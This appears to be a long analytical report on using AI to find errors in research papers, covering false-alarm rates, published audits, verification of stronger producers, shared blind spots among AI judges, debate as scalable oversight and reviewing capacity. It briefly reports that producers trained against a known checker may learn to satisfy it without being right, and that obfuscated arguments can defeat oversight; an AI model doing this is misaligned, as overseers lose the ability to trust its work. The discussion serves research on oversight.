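A review can be helpful without finding an error. One reviewer of the home working survey might suggest a clearer introduction, six relevant studies and a better graph, all helpful and correct. Another might write only that the overall average is impossible. An author or editor could reasonably prefer the first review, but only the second reviewer has found an error. In its instructions, rapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive suggestions and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard, which favours the first kind of review.

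King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) sees results like theirs as limited evidence that AI can help authors improve a paper, and argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. To decide, the editor needs to know how likely a serious error is to remain after a favourable review. Preference scores don't measure that likelihood, and the confidence scores tested on CRED are not yet reliable enough to estimate it.

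## How much do false alarms add to the cost of checking?

Benchmarks usually test checkers on papers known to contain errors. The collection in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, for example, has 83 papers with 91 errors. In the ordinary literature, most individual claims are sound, so a checker has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to find a real error.

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 10 of which are wrong. It flags 8 of the wrong claims and about 50 (5%) of the 990 sound ones. Only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms are real, a precision of about 14%, even though it catches most errors and is right about 95% of sound claims.

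If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall and *f* the share of sound claims it flags, then:

precision = (*r* × *e*) / (*r* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*))

The table gives the precision of a checker with 80% recall.

| Claims that are wrong | Flags 5% of sound claims | Flags 1% | Flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% | 99% |
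| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |

Better recall barely changes these figures. If the checker in the example found all 10 errors, its precision would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it instead found the same number of errors as before but flagged 1% of sound claims rather than 5%, its precision would rise to 45%.

Some errors are much rarer than one in 1,000. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an AI audit by Columbia University researchers, who found 4,046 likely fake references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. A checker that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references would have raised about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every likely fake.

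In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, notes that the researchers validated their approach on 500 records. She says confidence in the findings depends more on how they designed and validated the system than on the headline number. The choice of records matters a great deal. Checking 500 references the system had flagged would give a good estimate of its precision. But 500 references picked at random would probably include no fakes, and a system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references would have a 61% chance of raising no false alarm among them.

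### The time it takes to confirm an alarm

If an expert needs 30 minutes to confirm or dismiss each alarm, the 58 alarms take 29 hours, or about 3.6 hours per real error. Examining all 1,000 claims at the same speed would take 500 hours. A checker can therefore save most of the work for someone who would otherwise have checked every claim, even if about six in seven of its alarms are false. But it adds work for an author who has to spend half an hour answering a false accusation.

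False alarms may also take longer to deal with than real errors. An expert can confirm an error in ten minutes with a counterexample, but dismissing a false alarm may require working through the whole argument that the checker misunderstood. If that takes an hour each time, the expert spends more than six hours per real error.

Running the checker costs little by comparison. lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors* quotes a *Nature* report that two early projects, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, could analyse a paper for between 15 cents and a few dollars. Experts are also hard to recruit, which is partly why Zhang and Abernethy used language models as judges. An AI judge can compare an alarm with a documented error, but it has no such reference when the alleged error is new.

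A second automated check can remove many false alarms before anyone has to read them. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real errors and rejects 90% of the false alarms. The expert then receives about 12 alarms, of which seven are real, and spends about 50 minutes per error instead of 3.6 hours. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, such as misreading the same symbol.

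### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used two checks of this kind to audit 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues: the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. In a separate pass, it rechecked the list and removed anything it considered a false alarm. It also marked mistakes as "substantive" if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The researchers instructed it to ignore matters of judgement, such as novelty and the choice of experiments.

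The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers checked all 316 that it flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also missed 40% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in a separate test, so the papers may contain more mistakes than it flagged.

The 83.2% may not apply to the whole audit. The researchers chose the 60 papers from those with at least one alarm marked substantive, which made up only about 27% of the 2,500. They also judged their own checker's alarms, which may have made them more lenient.

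The number of alarms per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If 17% of the alarms in 2021 were false, the number of false alarms per paper would have had to more than quadruple to account for it.

A precision of 83% requires a very low false-alarm rate, because a paper contains so many things to check. The checker raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers. If each paper had 200 equations, numbers and other checkable statements, the checker examined 12,000 of them, and its false-alarm rate was less than 0.5%.

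The AI cost less than $0.50 per paper, or at most $30 for the 60 papers. If an expert's time costs $15 per alarm, checking the 316 alarms would cost $4,740, more than 99% of the total cost. The total would be about $18 per confirmed mistake, or about $55 if we count only the 86 mistakes the researchers considered substantive.

Many of the false alarms were easy to dismiss. In one case, the software that converted the paper to text had dropped a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√*n* appeared as 1/*n*. A person can see this by opening the original file. In another, the paper used the letter *Z* for a quantity that other papers usually call something else, and the checker flagged the notation even though the paper defined it precisely.

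Some of the real mistakes took more thought to assess. One paper claimed that its method for summarising a network would always give different networks different summaries, provided that the functions it used never gave different inputs the same output. The checker flagged an unjustified step in the proof, but didn't establish whether the theorem was false or only badly proved. A human reviewer settled this by thinking of a counterexample, which anyone can check in a minute. It uses two networks, each with two unconnected points, labelled 0 and 2 in one and 1 and 3 in the other. If the method swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and then pools the old and new labels, both networks produce the summary 0, 1, 2, 3, so the theorem is false.

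Suggested corrections need checking too. The checker proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes. The researchers judged 157 of them to be right, enough to fix 65% of the mistakes, but somebody had to recognise that the other 50 were inadequate.

### The astrophysics audit

In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer published the results of using Claude Opus 5.5 to audit astrophysics papers. Handmer's announcement, quoted in *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), describes an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000 and "progressively more thorough checks on thousands more". Handmer reported nearly 1,000 major errors in often-cited papers and said that most of the errors remain uncorrected. The project's website lists 872.

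Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objects that the audit of 50,000 papers was superficial. It checked for signs such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little wrong. The 872 errors come from the 659 papers that the AI examined in depth: 200 of the most cited and 459 that Handmer added later. That is about 1.3 major errors per paper, so either major errors are common in these papers or many of the 872 are false alarms.

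Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, read a few of the alarms about papers he knew. The first alarm on the list concerns a 2015 paper that simulated how the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity has changed over time. Metallicity is the proportion of heavier elements in a galaxy. Astronomers estimate it from the galaxy's light using methods called calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the simulation agrees with observations only if one uses different calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

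Torrey thought the claim that the simulation matched the observations was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. He also objected that the audit's corrected version relied too heavily on one calibration. The field generally avoids this because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the audit lists as criticising the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

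Durrett concludes that many of the 872 "errors" are the AI's own, and that the project has led to "spending human time fixing AI's errors, not the other way around". A few readings by one expert show that the list contains false alarms, but they can't show how many. A random sample could provide an estimate. If specialists read 60 randomly chosen alarms and confirmed half, the share of real errors in the full list would probably be between 37% and 63%. At an hour per alarm, this would take 60 hours, compared with 872 hours for the full list.

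### Five alarms in mathematics

A much smaller audit produced no false alarms. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of mathematics that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, and he confirmed all five.

One alarm concerned a paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote in 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain objects incorrectly, but added that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. Castillo-Ramirez's co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other alarms were more serious and included counterexamples to theorems as stated.

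Five correct alarms out of five are too few to show that this kind of checking is more precise than Bianchi and colleagues' audit. A checker with a precision of 83% would have a 40% chance of getting all five right. The AI also raised far fewer alarms. At 4.66 per paper, a few dozen papers would have produced more than a hundred. Mathematics papers may contain fewer mistakes, or the AI may have reported only high-confidence findings, which would raise its precision but lower its recall. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

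He thinks the main advantage is that each alarm takes little work to check. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, he can verify it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He also suggests that journals could offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees could look into any specific objections it produces.

### Witnesses and conventions

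The counterexamples in mathematics and the disputed calibration in astrophysics differ in who can settle them. Any mathematician can test a counterexample, and the result doesn't depend on their opinion of the paper. Jané and Mvududu reported 139 violations of research integrity in their first two audits of clinical trials. Some of these were averages that were arithmetically impossible, which any reader can check by redoing the sums.

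The alarm about calibrations has no such witness, so to judge it a reader has to know which calibrations astronomers trust and how closely a simulation must match observations before they say the two agree. Torrey could apply that knowledge at once, but Durrett, an AI expert, had to ask him. An audit of a whole field therefore needs many different specialists to confirm its alarms, even if a single model raised them all.

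Other alarms come without a witness but have a definite answer. According to the fourth entry on Handmer's list, a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although the 2018 paper that introduced it claims that it does. In principle, someone can settle this by comparing the total momentum before and after a simulated explosion, but they have to understand the method well enough to set up the calculation.

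AI may soon take over much of this work. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. An agent running GPT-6-Astra answered 98% correctly for less than $3 per problem. If AI can settle disputed calculations this reliably, confirming them will cost far less than a day of a specialist's time. AI would help less with the dispute over calibrations, which is about how to interpret the evidence.

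Experts can agree that an error is real and still disagree about how much it matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that human reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another and with the AI about which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 mistakes were in both groups.

A correct alarm can also draw attention to a less important error while a more basic one goes unnoticed. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name on the social network Mastodon, received a short paper with a valid counterexample to a lemma in one of his own papers. He suspected that the sender had used AI. The main theorem of that section didn't need the lemma, so it still held. But the sender had missed an earlier mistake, an incorrect description of a definition that all the later results used. A measure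 of precision would still count this alarm as fully correct.

Once someone has confirmed or dismissed an alarm, nobody else should need to repeat the work. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Journals rarely publish corrections, and many mistakes known to specialists are never written down. Without a shared record, two readers who run the same checker on the same paper may each spend an hour dismissing the same false alarm.

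## Do errors become harder to find as producers improve and tasks grow longer?

Today's checkers may perform differently on future research, because the problems could be harder, the producers more capable, and each piece of work longer. These changes often come together, since people tend to give the longest and hardest projects to the best producers, but they affect checking differently. A checker may be unable to solve a harder problem itself. A more capable producer makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be less obvious. Longer work has more places for a mistake.

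### Harder problems and stronger producers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effect of harder problems from that of stronger producers. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems had definite answers and came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 were in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. Every model answered each problem 64 times, and the average share of correct answers determined the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged whether worked solutions to the problems were correct, without seeing the official answers.

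As problems became harder, checkers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct solutions, which in research would mean more false alarms. The share of wrong solutions they rejected, which is their recall, showed no clear trend. This seems to be because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the answers. If they get a hard problem wrong, they may reject a correct solution because it disagrees with their own. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

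When producers were stronger, checkers accepted slightly more of their correct solutions but missed far more of their errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weak models often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or stopped before giving an answer. Strong models did this less, but they might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the rest of the solution looked fine.

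So even when a better producer makes fewer mistakes, at least as many can get past the checker. Suppose Llama gets 50 out of 100 problems wrong and Qwen3 gets 20 wrong. At the rates above, the checker would miss 16 of Llama's errors and about 17 of Qwen3's.

Using a stronger checker did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were also better checkers, with a correlation above 0.9. But on hard mathematical problems, even the best solvers checked solutions with only about 65% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong solutions, where guessing would give 50%.

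All these models are now old, and most of them answer without reasoning at length. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two models that do reason at length, and strong producers' errors were still harder to catch. But the two models also caught fewer errors on harder problems, so the finding that difficulty doesn't affect recall may not apply to today's reasoning models.

### What newer studies add

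More recent work supports the finding about strong producers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers can judge an answer from a model's explanation of it. They compared seven models on five benchmarks, with three small commercial models as the readers. On every benchmark, the more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for judging the answer, and the difference came mostly from wrong answers.

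The way companies train models may be one reason errors become harder to find. Zhu and colleagues studied wrong answers to school arithmetic problems by Tulu 3.1, a small open model, using only those that a reader had accepted without seeing an explanation. When the model had learned only from example answers, readers who saw its explanations recognised 72% of these answers as wrong. After the model was further trained on which of two answers people or models prefer, the share fell to 60%. More generally, a producer trained against a known checker may learn to satisfy the checker without being right.

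*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested more capable checkers, though newer models have since overtaken them too. Eleven models judged 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which experts had also graded. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but only 55% for the right reason. It also rejected 21% of the valid ones, nearly always because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault. Claude Opus 4.8 was more lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 38% of the flawed ones. Both would probably do better on typical proofs, because the researchers selected proofs that another model had judged inconsistently over repeated attempts.

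Most of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained unjustified reasoning or an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues suggest that finding such errors requires looking at the whole argument instead of checking each line. GPT-5.5 also missed errors of a kind that it rarely made itself. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, occurred in only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs but made up 25 of the 112 errors it missed as a checker.

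However, they also found that on 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Progress in AI therefore improves checkers as well as producers. The rise in recall on CRED, the test built on economics papers, shows the same thing. But checkers may still fall behind if errors become subtler faster than checkers improve.

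As producers improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may also be cases where faulty reasoning leads to a correct conclusion. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these are to identify. It is a collection of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. In one test, models read an argument about whether a computer program was correct and had to explain the argument's flaw. The best model succeeded 77% of the time. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model succeeded only 40% of the time and the human experts 26%. The experts often disagreed, so some of these cases may not have had a clear answer.

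Recchia and colleagues also found that noticing a flaw and identifying it are different abilities. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at explaining the flaw. A checker like this flags a solution without usefully identifying the error, so an expert has to find it. Experts can find this difficult too. In medicine, the best model identified 80% of the errors, while a single clinician identified 34%.

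### Longer work

A checker is less likely to catch every error in a longer task if it contains more errors, even if each error is no harder to find. If the checker catches each error with probability *r*, independently of the others, it catches all *n* errors with probability *r*^*n*.

| Errors in the work | Each caught with 90% probability | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
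| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of catching all 20 errors, the checker would need about a 99.7% chance of catching each one. The table may also be too optimistic, because checkers tested on CRED caught a smaller share of errors when a paper contained more than one.

Longer work is harder to certify as correct, but easier to reject if it is careless, because the checker needs to find only one of its errors. A checker with a 10% chance of catching each error independently has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

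Some errors also involve two distant parts of a text, such as a definition in one chapter and a calculation that uses it differently in another. A paper with 50 claims has 1,225 pairs that could conflict, while a report with 500 claims has 124,750, about a hundred times as many. A checker has to work out which pairs matter, though it doesn't need to compare them all.

Checking the work twice can make it much more likely that every error is found. If two checkers each catch 90% of errors independently, together they miss only 1%, and the chance of catching all 20 errors rises from 12% to 82%. The improvement is smaller if both checkers tend to miss the same errors.

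### Shared blind spots

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If they miss errors with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share of errors both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, the average correlation was 0.36 between two models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of errors.

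| Correlation | Errors both checkers miss | Chance that they catch all 20 between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 51% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |

Choosing a second checker from another family helps in this example, but less than choosing a more accurate one. If the second checker came from the same family but missed only 5% of errors, both would miss about 2.9%. In the experiment, the benefit of mixing families was small and inconsistent. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, versus 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

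Checkers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so nobody can tell from the answers alone that they are wrong.

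Adding more checkers brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* judges is worth is approximately:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

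Other tests give similar estimates. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a group of checkers can be useful even if it is worth far fewer independent judges than it has members.

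Models may share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models and models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, each new checker will catch more errors, but adding a second checker will help less than expected from its accuracy alone.

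Leading models also appear to fail in different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of AI agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Whether these overlaps are low depends on how often the judges were wrong. Suppose overlap is the number of errors two judges share, divided by the number that either makes. Two independent judges would then overlap by about 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, and about 18% if each was wrong 30% of the time.

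Different checkers can therefore find different errors and still share a blind spot, like the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test.

A producer and a checker share the most blind spots when they are the same model, and research agents often judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they would correct in someone else's text, which suggests that they have the necessary knowledge but don't use it. Inserting a phrase that normally introduces a correction reduced this blind spot by 89% on average.

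### More time, better tools and smaller tasks

Spending more computing time on a check by repeating it helps, but much less than it would if the repeated checks were independent. Kong and colleagues trained their own checker and had it read each proof eight times, accepting a proof only if it passed every reading. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81% to 79%. If the readings had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed, but 15% did, so the checker was mostly repeating its own mistakes. Independent readings would also have rejected most of the valid proofs, because each proof had to pass all eight.

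Tools and outside information can help with checking in ways that another reading can't. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong answers became easier to recognise when they added an external fact-check for factual questions, or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem for mathematics. Rewriting the explanation in a different style didn't help, and neither did having the model state how confident it was. The strongest example of a tool is a proof assistant such as Lean, which doesn't become less reliable when the producer is more capable or the proof is millions of lines long, though no such tool can check whether a survey measures job satisfaction.

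Dividing the check into narrower tasks can also help. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small models often repeat a proof's faulty reasoning or fill a gap themselves without reporting it. They used an AI agent to write 12 specialised prompts for gpt-oss-120B, an open model. One has the model repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. The model found 137 of 140 errors using all 12 prompts, and 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The agent had refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

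These prompts also rejected many correct proofs, and some rejected more than a third of them. The researchers therefore built another set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On a separate collection of proofs, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, another small model, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Prompting models to check proofs strictly step by step made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27%. Naik and colleagues think that a model focusing on individual steps may miss the overall structure that explains an apparent inconsistency. Such a model could also miss the errors that Kong and colleagues found, which are visible only in the argument as a whole.

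### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a proposed way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Each system is meant to point out the other's errors, so that the judge only has to confirm them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate improves the judgments of 507 people and several AI models. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Advice from a single AI system made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to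 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said.

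All the strong models in these experiments were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict whether debate would help. That depended on whether the critic knew something the judge did not. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. A single independent critique may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than a full debate.

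Debate doesn't remove the disadvantage of supervising a stronger system. Joshua Engels and co-authors studied this in four games, including debate and a game about finding hidden weaknesses in code (*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, 2025, as summarised by Elasky and colleagues). For a given skill gap between overseer and system, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but its chance of success fell in all four games as the system became stronger.

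A critic may also be able to tell that a long argument's conclusion is probably wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Theorists call such arguments obfuscated. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A critic who challenges ten steps at random has a 1% chance of including the faulty one. The judge would probably find all ten steps valid and might then trust the argument more. The critics in the cosmology dispute were in a similar position until Sawala identified the wrong distances. A newer form of debate is designed to reduce this risk by having one system break an argument into parts and another estimate how likely each part is to be true, but the case for it is mainly theoretical.

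One response is to require producers to make their work clear enough to check. In the benchmark by Marro and colleagues, a critic can object that an answer is too obscure to check, for example because it asserts a major claim without justification. If the judges agree, the answer counts as a failure even if nobody has shown that it is wrong. This rule stops a producer from winning with an argument that nobody can follow, but it can also reject a correct result that the producer can't yet explain clearly.

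## Can AI error hunters keep pace with AI research producers?

Even a checker that finds nearly every error will fall behind if papers arrive faster than people can act on its reports. Four monthly rates determine whether this happens: how many papers producers write, how many the checker scans, how many alarms someone confirms or dismisses, and how many errors someone corrects. Work piles up wherever one stage is slower than the one before it.

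Suppose AI producers write 1,000 papers a month and an AI checker flags five possible errors in each. If an expert needs 20 minutes to decide whether each one is real, checking all 5,000 takes about 1,670 hours, the full-time work of more than ten people. Lowering the price of a scan from $10 to nothing would not reduce those hours.

Now suppose only two experts are available, each for 160 hours a month. Suppose also that 80% of the alarms are real, and that authors or editors correct one in ten of the errors the experts confirm.

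| Stage | Number per month |
|---|---|
| Papers written | 1,000 |
| Papers scanned | 1,000 |
| Alarms raised | 5,000 |
| Alarms settled | 960 |
| Errors confirmed | 768 |
| Errors corrected | 77 |

The checker found 4,000 real errors, but authors and editors corrected about 2% of them. Eight more experts could settle nearly all the alarms, but there would still be fewer than 400 corrections.

If *N* is the number of papers per month, *A* the alarms per paper, *V* the hours needed to settle each one and *H* the expert hours available, software must settle at least this share of the alarms to prevent a backlog:

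1 − *H* / (*N* × *A* × *V*)

For two experts, the share is 81% at 1,000 papers a month, 90% at 2,000 and 98% at 10,000. Software can settle an alarm about a miscalculated average by redoing the calculation, but an alarm about a confounded comparison requires judgement, and an AI making that judgement may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the paper.

Corrections would also have to become faster. An AI agent could fix the coding bug in the survey of home working, rerun the analysis and rewrite the results without much human help. But fixing the confounded comparison would require new data, which would take months to collect.

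### How fast papers arrive

Project APE generated the 1,000 economics papers described earlier at a rate of about 250 a month. At five alarms per paper and 20 minutes per alarm, checking the alarms at that pace would have required between two and three full-time experts. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had finished scanning the papers by 6 September 2026 but were still analysing the results more than four months after the last paper. Building and testing the checkers may account for some of the delay.

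Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Most of the increase came after September 2025, when arXiv received 26,000 submissions, according to the research institute Data & Society. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers.

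After arXiv capped submissions per author in October, the monthly total rose again, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data can't show whether the cap has slowed the growth.

A cap on submissions helps checkers keep pace by slowing producers, but it restricts good papers as well as bad ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that human moderators' limited time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Someone who uses AI and laboratory automation may go from question to result in days, and arXiv counts even rejected submissions towards the cap. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

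Conference submissions have grown quickly too. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before. Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shares a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou saying that the conference received more than in all previous years combined. Not every submission will need a full review, since AAAI sent only 22,977 of its submissions to that stage.

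Other figures suggest a smaller increase. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the blogger paulgp finds that growth rates rose in most places, but much less than they would in a deluge. In machine learning, the number of papers grew by 18% a year both before and after 2024. At that rate, the number doubles in about four years, compared with two for arXiv as a whole.

Submissions have grown faster at small journals than at large ones. In early 2026 they rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500 (The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026)). The smallest journals are also the least selective, and they probably have the fewest people to check the extra papers.

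AI can also make each paper take longer to assess, raising *V* in the formula as well as *N*. Moderators at arXiv used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and bad writing was often a sign of bad work. One of them told Data & Society that polished but meaningless papers can be impossible to spot without more careful reading.

### What happens after the scan

At AAAI's 2026 conference, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than $1 each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run Python code and search the web, and it criticised and revised each review before submitting it.

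In a separate test, the system found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single request to a language model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). These scores are modest by the standards of the tests described earlier. The pilot took place in late 2025.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

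Among the reviewers and their overseers, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. These answers suggest that scanning every paper had much less effect on decisions than one might expect from the number of reviews, though a review can be useful without changing anyone's mind, for example by confirming a suspicion.

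The conference had enough people to check the AI's alarms. At five alarms per paper and 20 minutes per alarm, checking 22,977 papers would take about 38,000 hours, or less than an hour and a half for each of AAAI's more than 28,000 committee members. Each paper would take 100 minutes, slightly less than the 109 minutes that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent on a single review. A conference could therefore make time for this by replacing one ordinary review of each paper with an expert's check of the AI's alarms, though it would lose whatever that reviewer would have noticed independently.

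arXiv has no such committee. Settling five alarms on each of October's 42,152 submissions would take about 70,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 440 experts. Most published papers are in the same position, because reviewers stop working on a paper once a journal accepts it.

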